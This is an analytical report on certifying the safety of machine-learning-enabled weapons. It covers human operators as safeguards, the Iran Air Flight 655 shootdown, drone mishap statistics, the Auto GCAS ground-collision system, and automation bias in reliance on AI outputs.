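Adding an operator removes one impractical task but leaves others that may be nearly as hard. Index 2 still requires an analysis of architecture and design, and Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what such an analysis means for a neural network that even its developer only partly understands.

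The programme can also leave the function at index 1, record a High risk because the code analysis is missing, and ask the responsible official to accept that risk. Managers will dislike this, but the official then knows what evidence is missing. If the programme instead adds an approval button and claims category 3, it no longer has to record the same gap as a High risk.

Nagy and Sivapragasam's proposed scheme classes a function as an "AI type" if developers build it from approximated data, such as simulations, or from only a sample of the cases it could encounter. Designers must then explain why conventional code would not be enough. They must also document whether a person or conventional technology could check the function and, if neither can, describe its weaknesses and training data.

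Another approach is to replace code review with work that suits a learned model. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes fourteen level-of-rigour tasks that Nagy developed for AI. They cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, and which of them a programme carries out depends on the confidence it needs. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) puts nine of the tasks into a development plan that a buyer can require from a contractor. These tasks would produce evidence about the model itself, which adding an operator does not.

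### Interdependence analysis

Nagy and Miller use interdependence analysis to decide where a person could take part. It comes from Coactive Design, a method published in 2014 for designing teamwork between people and robots. The analyst breaks a job into tasks and subtasks and lists the capacities each one needs, such as recognising a customer. Each capacity gets a row in a table, with columns for whoever performs it and whoever supports the performer.

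Colours show how well a performer can do the work. Green means able, yellow means less than perfectly reliable, orange means some capacity but not enough, and red means none. The colours have different meanings in the supporter columns. The analyst can read across the table to see which capacities have several workable combinations of human and machine and which have only one, so that a single failure could stop the job. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, but argue that the exercise makes analysts think carefully about how the human and the algorithm interact.

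For each row, the analyst then asks how the partners can work together, under three headings. Observability means the operator can see what the machine is doing and what state it is in. Predictability means the operator can foresee what it will do next, and directability means the operator can change what it does.

Nagy and Miller try this on an invented mission in which robots deliver packages. Planning software chooses the robots and routes, a truck carries two robots part of the way, and the robots walk the rest. A vision model identifies the recipient. Nagy and Sivapragasam use the same scenario and add that the packages are hazardous and that delivering one to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. With these details, the example resembles a military strike more than an ordinary delivery.

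The operator works through a screen with seven functions. One shows what the robot is doing and lets the operator change who receives the package, and another lets the operator check the recipient by eye. The other five only let the operator take manual control, cancel a delivery, abort the operation, change the success threshold for choosing a recipient and delivery method, or switch recognition or navigation from machine learning to a traditional method. These five give the operator the means to intervene, which is the last condition for stopping a mishap, but do little to help the operator notice that intervention is necessary. Other displays partly fill this gap by showing the robot's position, planned route and statistics.

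In the row for recognising the recipient, Nagy and Miller suggest that a human "checking the identity as seen by the robot" reduces autonomy. They admit that other systems may not allow such a check and that somebody may then have to accept the risk. The operator could well catch a mistake that the vision model makes on a clear picture, but both would struggle if the camera were dirty or the street dark.

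The row for a simpler algorithm, which picks the best inputs for route planning, shows how the method leads to a lower rating. Nagy and Miller say that if the algorithm gave a poor recommendation, a person could inspect the statistics and correct or rerun the calculation. The person might also spot tampering by an enemy. The person could introduce errors too, but Nagy and Miller expect proper training to deal with that. They conclude that an evaluator could rate the algorithm's criticality as relatively low.

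For this row, the table lists the evaluator as the supporting human, although the text also mentions the user. An evaluator who checks the algorithm before certification will not be watching when it plans a real mission, so this check would be testing and should not count as operator control.

### Thirty-one causes and 465 combinations

The reviewers also need to know what might go wrong. Nagy and Miller use a list by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School, which sorts 31 root causes of AI failure into eight groups. The groups are training data (seven causes), data validation (four), the learning algorithm (four), the data met in operation (three), the complexity of the situation (two), operator trust (four), operator error (three) and attacks by an adversary (four).

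In one of Nagy and Miller's examples, somebody labels a navigation point as 1,500 feet high when it is 1,500 metres high. The label is about 3,400 feet too low, so a missile that relies on it may fly into a hillside.

Any of the causes might affect any of a weapon's functions, from storage to detonation. Nagy and Miller multiply 31 causes by at least 15 functions to get at least 465 combinations for NOSSA to assess. Their printed list of general weapon functions has only 13 entries, which would give 403 combinations, but the review would be very large either way. Some combinations will be irrelevant, since few weapons use machine learning while in storage.

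The figure also covers only one cause at a time, although unrepresentative training data and an overreliant operator are each much more dangerous when they occur together. A reviewer who wanted to consider every pair of the 31 causes would have 465 to assess for each function.

Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, reproduced Johnson's list and studied three air and missile defence scenarios. In the ballistic missile scenario, the operators are part of the hazard because they do not trust the system. Another scenario concerns a ship whose system learned from faulty training data.

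### The premise about the operator

Miller and Nagy's five-step argument concerns the work a programme must do. To conclude that the weapon is safe enough with less analysis of the model, one must also assume that the added operator catches enough of the model's errors and does not tend to fail when the model does.

Nagy and Miller's own material gives reasons to doubt this. Five of the twelve AI failure modes in their table concern the operator, who may trust the system too little or too much, ignore it, misunderstand it or introduce errors. Seven of Johnson's 31 root causes also concern operators. Adding a person to approve a turret's choices may prevent some mishaps, but it also creates new ways for the system to fail. For example, the person may approve a choice without looking, which cannot happen if the turret fires by itself. Designers who add an approver therefore have to show that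 the benefit outweighs the added risk.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), written at the Naval Postgraduate School for the Navy's aviation developers, challenges the premise. It reports that human supervisors of automated systems are "often ineffective". They misread which mode the machine is in, come to depend on it, tire of alarms and long watches, or lose skills they no longer practise. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) likewise warns that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

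Kroll and Berzins consider these problems manageable. Their evidence shows that a programme cannot assume an operator is effective just because the design includes one, not that operators are useless. The programme would need results from trials with the same interface and kind of crew, but the rules for choosing a control category do not require a measured catch rate.

The wording of category 3 already includes the other half of the premise, independence. An operator can check the model independently by using a second sensor or an intelligence source that the model did not use. Showing the model's output more clearly does not make the check independent, because an operator who relies on that output will often be wrong when the model is. A later section calculates how much a shared weakness raises the combined error rate.

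Nagy and Miller identify part of the problem when they write that without the user's confidence in how well the algorithm handles real-world issues, "final approval authority is meaningless". They want the screen to show when input data are missing, how the algorithm has estimated them and how good the estimate is, which would help an operator judge a route. But approval works only if operators reject the bad recommendations and accept the good ones. Confidence is a poor test of this, since the operators who approve everything may be the most confident.

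One argument for the method is that it makes designers specify what the operator can see and do. According to Nagy and Miller, not all designers appreciate how far the user and the algorithm depend on each other, and some build no connection between them. A blank entry in the table would reveal a missing connection early, while the design is still easy to change. Nagy and Miller suggest that NOSSA consider requiring the analysis with each application for certification, and that evaluators add a column for suspected root causes. They also want frequent reviews after a system enters service. They write that the technique does not completely solve the problem of evaluating machine learning in weapons.

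This is a good defence of interdependence analysis as a design tool, since a programme that uses it may well end up with a better screen and a more capable operator. But the table records only that a means of intervention exists and how well the analyst thinks each party could perform. To justify a lower index for the model, a programme would also need to test whether operators succeed.

### Where an operator ranks among safety measures

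Elsewhere in the same standard, the Department of Defense trusts people much less. It lists five kinds of mitigation in order of decreasing effectiveness and tells programmes to use a lower one when those above it are infeasible or do not reduce the risk enough. The examples in the table apply the list to the classifier trained only on desert pictures.

| Order of preference | Example |
|---|---|
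| 1. Eliminate the hazard through design selection | Use the classifier only to sort archived pictures, so that no weapon depends on it |
| 2. Reduce the risk through design alteration | Retrain the model on snow scenes |
| 3. Add engineered features or devices | Fit a lock that blocks firing when a separate sensor detects snow |
| 4. Provide warning devices | Alert the operator that the scene differs from the training pictures |
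| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Teach operators to doubt labels in snow |

Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. The department also bars them from claiming that any amount of doctrine, training or warnings has eliminated a hazard.

An operator who approves firing falls under more than one category in this list. The circuit that prevents the turret from firing without a button press is an engineered feature, and it can be very reliable. But whether the operator is right to press the button depends largely on warnings, procedures and training, which rank fourth and fifth. A programme that credits the whole arrangement as an engineered safeguard treats the operator's judgement as if it were as reliable as the circuit.

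Johnson's own scheme of controls, which Green reproduces, makes a similar distinction. Its four headings are inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Human override comes under safe failure, while training and posted warnings are procedural safeguards. A system with an override that nobody has been trained to use would therefore lack one of the procedural safeguards.

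The order of preference also shows a weakness in Nagy and Miller's answer to operator error. They add a person because the model is hard to analyse, then rely on training to control the person's mistakes. For a fatal hazard, much of the safety then depends on the least preferred kind of mitigation. Their option to switch from machine learning to a traditional method ranks higher because it changes the design and could remove the model from the task.

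### Revisions to the standard

According to Green, the headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command drafted MIL-STD-882F, a successor to the current standard, in January 2021. The cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking", because analysts had long assumed that software was deterministic. The draft was to include an Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index, but the index was unfinished.

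The Pentagon then set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical team had found 62 gaps, and that the Air Force would prepare 882F only if the group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it. The September 2023 amendment had added material on civilian harm. No 882F appears to have been published since.

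Other official documents on AI have since appeared. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) gives guidance on airworthiness certification for aircraft programmes, and the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Because these documents deal with certification and testing, programmes still take their control categories from 882E.

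The Army's aviation and missile command has begun to adapt its rules. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, lists the criteria for software control and the level of rigour among the parts that need to change. The command's safety office also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a technique for finding unsafe actions by any controller, human or automated, even when no component has failed.

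Under this technique, engineers ask when each action would lead to a hazard. Unlike the control categories, the method treats the operator's approval as a possible cause of the mishap from the start. The turret's operator might approve an engagement with a civilian lorry or fail to cancel one. The operator might also cancel only after the gun has fired, or leave an approval in force so long that the turret engages the next vehicle. Mutuel reports that the command's use of the method on a future helicopter programme uncovered missing interfaces and produced new test cases, but calls such methods an incomplete solution.

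## How an operator can cause a mishap in an otherwise safe system

The turret's operator can cause a mishap with one wrong approval, even if the gun and its recogniser work perfectly. Operators can also contribute to a mishap much earlier, when they choose the task, the place or the settings. Their contributions fall into six kinds.

| Kind of contribution | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong set-up or tasking | An operator gives an uncrewed minesweeper the wrong area to sweep. |
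| Use outside the tested conditions | A unit takes the classifier trained on desert pictures into snow. |
| Misreading a correct display | A ship's crew takes a climbing airliner for a descending fighter. |
| Mode confusion (believing the machine is in a different state from its real one) | A soldier reads a position off a GPS receiver, unaware that it has switched from the target's position to its own. |
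| Overriding a correct output | An analyst rejects the label "civilian" for a lorry and approves a strike. |
| Disabling a protection | A pilot tires of needless automatic pull-ups, switches the system off and later flies into a hillside. |

In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American air controller changed the battery in a GPS receiver while calling in a strike. The receiver restarted showing its own position, the controller passed that position on, and the bomb killed three American soldiers (Vernon Loeb, *The Washington Post*, 2002).

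The CDAO's test guidance uses the minesweeper to illustrate how autonomy makes a set-up error more serious. The more autonomous the vessel, the fewer chances the operator has to correct a bad input later. Suppose an operator steers the vessel by remote control along five legs, and has a 50 per cent chance on each leg of noticing that the area is wrong. The operator will miss the error on all five legs about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If the vessel plans and sweeps the whole area by itself after a single check at launch, the operator will miss the error half the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because an operator who misread the chart at the start may keep misreading it.

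One mishap can involve several of the six kinds. Misplaced trust, faded skills or a poorly designed console can contribute to any of them. Poor console design contributed to Patriot missile crews shooting down allied aircraft in 2003.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Aegis used conventional software and recorded its sensor data and the buttons the crew pressed. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

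The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The flight left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. American ships had standing instructions to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was labelled an assumed enemy before anyone aboard the Vincennes had made a mistake.

The first mistake concerned the airliner's identity. An aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. The airliner answered in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The operator responsible for identification also saw a reply on a separate indicator in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection moved with the aircraft,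 but the area the indicator queried stayed over Bandar Abbas until somebody moved it by hand. The investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable but did not find it. The Navy historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. Most of the air-defence team kept treating the aircraft as an F-14, and by the end what they believed about it differed from the recordings in almost every respect.

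| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II, with an F-14's code |
| Height | Climbing throughout, about 12,400 feet just before the order to fire | Descending, with 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles off its centre line | Off the centre line and apparently turning to attack |

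Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had said he would engage at 20 nautical miles but held back because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The crew broadcast repeated warnings on two distress frequencies, but nobody answered. The altitudes Rogers heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, he heard that it was descending. The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

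### Rival readings of the display

Fogarty's team could not reconcile the reported descent with the recordings and consulted Navy medical experts, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced they are watching an attack unconsciously fit new information to that belief. The petty officer who reported the descent did so although his console showed the aircraft climbing. He was making reports in every gap on the voice circuit because he feared that his superiors, distracted by the gunboats, would forget the aircraft. The investigators also thought it possible that he had simply read out the range, which was falling, and that he or his listeners had mistaken it for the height.

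Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, describes another explanation, from a thesis by Air Force captain Kristen Dotterway, in which the crew correctly read the data for the wrong aircraft. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, numbered it 4131. The computers kept 4131. A British warship then transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who still used the old number would get that aircraft's height and speed. Cox accepts this explanation and writes that Rogers himself asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines this explanation.

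The recordings give the swap explanation some support. One operator on Vincennes briefly selected track 4474 while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew attributed to the airliner. But 4474 dropped out of the system about forty seconds later, apparently before the reports of a descent reached Rogers. The investigators also ruled out a related fault, in which two tracks carry the same number at once. The swap therefore explains the wrong speed better than it explains the final altitude reports.

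Rogers objected to scenario fulfilment because five people at separate consoles were unlikely to misperceive the same thing. According to his memoir, which Roberts quotes, the medical team called such a shared misperception "highly implausible". The objection is weaker if the five influenced one another. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was not clear they had formed their views separately, and members of the team were listening to shared voice circuits. Some of the testimony also probably reflected faulty memory. One supervisor recalled a height of 7,800 feet, which the investigators matched to the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

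Nobody has settled whether stress contributed to the mishap, although some later accounts treat the question as settled. Fogarty wrote only that stress "may have played a major role". According to Roberts, psychologists who relied on Fogarty's report then told Congress that failings under stress had clearly contributed, and Congress funded a research programme on the subject.

Other critics ask why the ship was in a gunfight at all. Cox reports that it had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of gunboats that were not attacking merchant ships at the time, and that some naval officers thought Rogers's aggression had created the emergency. According to Cox, David Carlson, who commanded Sides, had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed that Vincennes had better information. The 1988 record is less favourable to Sides. Carlson testified that he had judged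 the aircraft no threat, partly because of its course and the F-14's weak record against ships. Two of his crew said they had recognised a scheduled flight and reported it, but the officer they named did not recall hearing them.

Whichever explanation is right, the displays made the error hard to spot. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height. Each console had a small read-out that gave the height as a number but did not show whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and Fogarty wanted the transponder query to follow the selected aircraft automatically. Yet Fogarty also concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", which can be true even when the design is poor. When parts of the findings leaked that August, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors.

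### Was the system otherwise safe?

A system is "otherwise safe" only if a reasonable operator would have used it without causing the mishap. Investigators can test this by imagining how other operators would have acted or, better, by putting them through the same events in a simulator. If only one of twenty trained crews shoots down an airliner, there is good reason to examine that crew, but if fifteen do, a new crew would probably do the same, and the fault lies mainly in the design.

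The test suggests that the GPS receiver's design was at fault. A controller under fire who has just changed a battery will naturally read the position on the screen, which doesn't look wrong. The transponder error on Vincennes is similar, because any operator who left the aircraft selected for 90 seconds would have been querying the wrong place.

The error about height is harder to judge. General George Crist of Central Command, who reviewed Fogarty's report, singled out the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. A quick look at the officer's read-out would have shown the aircraft climbing, but the officer passed on the report of a descent without checking. Several of the crew of Sides recalled the aircraft climbing, but they are only a rough comparison because they were not in a gunfight, and a fair substitute has to face the same noise, workload and fear.

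### The dispute over "human error"

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that operator error is a product of the environment in which people work. If designers build a confusing console and an operator makes a mistake with it, blaming "human error" identifies only the last event in the chain and leaves the console in place for the next operator. Leveson also distrusts statistics on human error, because investigators record operators' mistakes but rarely the occasions when an operator rescued a failing system, and they judge each decision knowing how it turned out.

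In *Behind Human Error* (2010), David Woods and colleagues argue that "human error" is a label people attach after the event, and that an investigation should start from it rather than stop there. They distinguish the "sharp end", where operators face the hazard, from the "blunt end", where managers, designers and rule-makers shape the operators' choices.

Much of the trouble on Vincennes came from how Rogers and the Navy had staffed and deployed the ship. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a different seat, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. The recordings show this officer repeatedly pressing "engage" when the system required a choice of weapon first. The Navy had also sent the ship into a narrow gulf with more than a thousand airline flights a week, although the ship's methods for telling friend from enemy were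 suited to the open ocean. Crowe defended that decision, arguing that Aegis was the best protection against Iran's shore-based missiles.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they may have had little control over. An analyst with ten seconds to approve each of a hundred computer-selected targets would fit this description well.

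Rogers fits it less well because he had full control over the decision to fire and, although the newspapers blamed the crew, the Navy later decorated him. Fogarty found no negligence by anyone, and the U.S. Department of Defense told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure of one person. The military shielded both its equipment and its people, and Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran.

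Critics usually reply to Leveson and Woods that individual negligence is real. A pilot may fly drunk, and a crew may switch off a protection because it is annoying or skip a check they had time to make. If investigators always traced such acts back to design, careful operators would bear the same responsibility as reckless ones, and commanders would have less reason to discipline anyone. Crist's criticism of the air-defence adviser is a plausible claim of individual negligence, though the adviser had only seconds to act on the last reports.

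The reply limits the case against "human error" more than it refutes it. Whether someone deserves punishment depends on what that person knew and could have done, which is a separate question from what would prevent the next mishap. Punishing one officer would not have made the large screens show height. Similarly, a drunk pilot may deserve a court martial even if the best prevention is a breath test before flights.

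### What the drone figures show

Statistics on drone mishaps depend heavily on how investigators use these labels. The most useful figure for human factors is 60.2 per cent, from a US Air Force study that Aviation Today's *Input/Output Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) summarises. The study found human factors in 133 of 221 mishaps in the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps from 1994 to 2003. A 2003 Pentagon reliability study had put human error at 17 per cent, and other studies put it between 34 and 51 per cent.

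Differences in definition may explain much of the spread. The Air Force study used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation. A mishap can therefore count as "human" because a squadron had too few instructors. The 60.2 per cent covers mishaps in which people at any level played a part, not only those that operators caused.

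Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, applied the same system to 95 mishaps and safety incidents involving the MQ-1 Predator aircraft from fiscal years 1997 to 2005. They looked for recurring combinations of causes, which are more useful to a designer than a single percentage. Such percentages can easily mislead. Merlin's slides, *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, attribute "by far" the greater share of mishaps to human factors but give a range of 21 to 68 per cent, most of which is below 50 per cent.

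Many mishaps cannot be assigned a single cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mechanical, Human Factors to Blame in Predator Mishap* describes a Predator that lost both alternators over Afghanistan and then all electrical power. Investigators also found that the operator had failed to assess the emergency adequately. Analysts could classify the loss as mechanical, human or both, and their choice would change the percentage of mishaps attributed to each cause.

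The share of mishaps attributed to operators may rise because the equipment has become safer. For example, a fleet might lose 30 aircraft to mechanical failure and 20 to operator error, so that operators account for 40 per cent of losses. If better engines then cut the mechanical losses to 5, the operators' share rises to 80 per cent, although they lose no more aircraft than before. To tell whether either kind of mishap has become more or less frequent, analysts need the number of each per flying hour.

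Mishap rates for the whole fleet fell as the Air Force flew its drones more. Predator flying hours rose from about 79,000 in fiscal 2007 to 239,000 in fiscal 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, and a safety engineer attributed the improvement to redesigned aircraft and systems. This was an official's explanation, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that equipment changes can reduce mishaps regardless of how many investigators attribute to human error.

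These percentages do not show whether operators make drones safer on balance, because the study of 221 mishaps could not include flights on which an operator prevented one. Removing operators who contributed to 133 mishaps might make drones safer if they had prevented 50 others, but it would lead to far more mishaps if they had prevented 500. The figures also end in 2005 and describe aircraft that people flew or supervised with little help from machine learning, so they are a poor guide to the operators of machine-learning systems.

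### A machine that checks the pilot

Sometimes the machine is a safeguard against the operator. F-16 fighter pilots have often flown undamaged aircraft into the ground because they were disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The Air Force counted 34 such mishaps between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of crash.

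The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over just before such a crash becomes unavoidable. It combines the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with a stored map of terrain heights. Many times a second it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. In simplified form, it takes control when, at any point *x* along that path,

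height of the recovery path at *x* − height of the terrain at *x* ≤ safety margin.

After the pull-up, the system returns control to the pilot. The timing is tight. An F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses roughly 210 metres of altitude while pulling out at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), not counting the altitude it loses while rolling upright. It drops another 125 metres for every second the pull-up is delayed.

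Making the system act earlier would have left more margin, but fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so an early threshold would often take control from a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. These nuisance activations could spoil an attack or steer the aircraft towards another in its formation. They would also lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. As a result, the system acts only when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already.

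Auto GCAS entered service in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which makes it, puts the total at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. One of the pilots saved, according to Edwards Air Force Base, was a student from an allied country who had passed out under high g-forces. Such cases are unusually good evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without it. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes into the ground is an estimate rather than a count of recorded cases. The Air Force has since added the system to the F-35, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining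 it on F-16s in March 2026.

Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. The engineers can calculate the lowest altitude at which an aircraft can safely pull up from a given speed and dive, then check the result in a test flight. They can also list many of the ways the system might fail, such as an error in the map or a new tower missing from it.

A learned version might estimate from a pilot's flying whether the pilot is still in control. It could then act earlier for an unconscious pilot and avoid interrupting an alert one, which would ease the trade-off between late rescues and nuisance activations. But its threshold would be harder to inspect, and a low nuisance rate in training flights might not hold for an unfamiliar manoeuvre in combat. Engineers could reduce these risks by keeping the written rule as a backstop and limiting the learned part to advice or warnings.

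Defence Blog notes that Auto GCAS has a pilot override, and a learned version would need one even more. An alert pilot could use the override to stop a needless pull-up. But if the model wrongly classified an unconscious pilot as still flying the aircraft, nobody in the cockpit could correct the error.

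## Trust and reliance

A pilot with an override still has to decide whether to use it. An analyst likewise has to decide whether to accept each label a recogniser gives a vehicle, and that decision depends partly on how much the analyst trusts the machine. Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a label or acting on it. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job in the conditions at hand.

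*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that people form from their beliefs about a machine and that leads them to rely on it or not. For safety, the difference between trust and reliance matters more than whether trust is the belief or the attitude, because reliance also depends on factors such as time pressure and rules. An analyst who distrusts a recogniser may accept its labels for lack of time to open the video, and one who trusts it completely may still open every video because the unit's rules require it.

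In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides for the Pentagon's developmental testers, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) give a competing definition of trustworthiness: how well an information system protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. This definition does not cover whether the system classifies objects correctly, so a recognition system could meet it perfectly and still label a school bus a launcher.

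Reliance on automation can go wrong in two ways, usually called misuse and disuse after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See trace misuse to overtrust and disuse to distrust, and call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. As an example of disuse, they describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

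Investigators can disagree about how to classify a mishap. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of disuse, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The 1988 investigation supports only part of this account. Aegis had the right data, but the ship had already labelled the aircraft an assumed enemy, so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

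### When an output is worth checking

A simple rule shows how much reliance is appropriate. An operator should check an output when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *H* is the harm a wrong output would do, and *C* is the cost of checking. Harm and cost must be in the same units, and the cost includes any danger from the delay. The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the operator should compare *p* × *d* × *H* with *C*.

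Suppose a recogniser labels 95 per cent of vehicles correctly overall but only 60 per cent of those in forest, and that one vehicle in ten is in forest. Its accuracy elsewhere must then be about 98.9 per cent. Out of 1,000 labels, 100 are for vehicles in forest, and 40 of those are wrong. The other 900 include only 10 errors, so four-fifths of all errors occur in forest.

If a check causes a loss of 10 units and a wrong label does 100 units of harm, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10 per cent. An operator who knows only the overall error rate of 5 per cent therefore never checks. In forest, however, the chance of error is 40 per cent, so the expected harm from an unchecked label is 40 units, four times the loss from a check. The table gives the total loss under three policies over 1,000 labels, first with these figures and then with the harm from a wrong label raised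 to 1,000 units.

| Policy | Checks | Errors that get through | Total cost if *H* = 100 | Total cost if *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 50 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check only in forest | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The operator who never checks the recogniser's labels expects 5 errors in every 100, which almost exactly matches the average over a month of mixed work. On days when the unit works in forest, however, the recogniser gets 40 in every 100 wrong.

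This operator lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or changes in its capability from one situation to the next. An operator with good specificity would trust the same recogniser over farmland and doubt it at the tree line.

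When a mistake could kill civilians, *H* is so large that the rule requires a check on nearly every label. The exception is when the check itself causes deaths, for example by delaying the response to an incoming missile. The operator then has to compare two large harms, and a poor estimate of *p* can do the most damage.

### How automation bias arises

Long runs of correct output encourage automation bias, which can lead operators to assume that nothing is wrong when a machine reports nothing, as well as to accept what it does report. Outside forest, the recogniser above has about a one in three chance of getting 100 labels in a row right. An analyst who begins with such a run has good evidence that the recogniser is accurate in open country, but may well also feel confident about its labels in forest, where the run provides no evidence.

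Steady accuracy also seems to make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators can therefore be worse at catching the errors of a better recogniser. The better recogniser may still be safer. If accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent while the operator's catch rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the errors that get through fall from 40 to 8 per thousand labels.

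Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's limited attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not prevent it. An analyst who is watching four video feeds and answering a radio will tend to neglect whichever feed the machine seems to be handling.

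Time pressure has a similar effect, because checking is the easiest step to skip. An operator in a hurry may be right to skip it if the delay is dangerous, but is biased if they skip it more often than the rule justifies.

A familiar format can also make readers trust an output more, as the standard report format did for the chatbot's finding in the 2026 ship incident. One incident cannot show how strong this effect is, but it fits the others, because a familiar format gives a busy reader a reason to skip the check.

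Operators sometimes trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standing procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault then lies with senior commanders, not with biased operators. They think early reports that Israeli personnel had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, requiring a higher level of confidence would have made more difference than having more vigilant reviewers.

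### False alarms and silence

Operators make errors of commission when they follow a wrong output, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied both kinds of error when an aid first fails after a run of correct work. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

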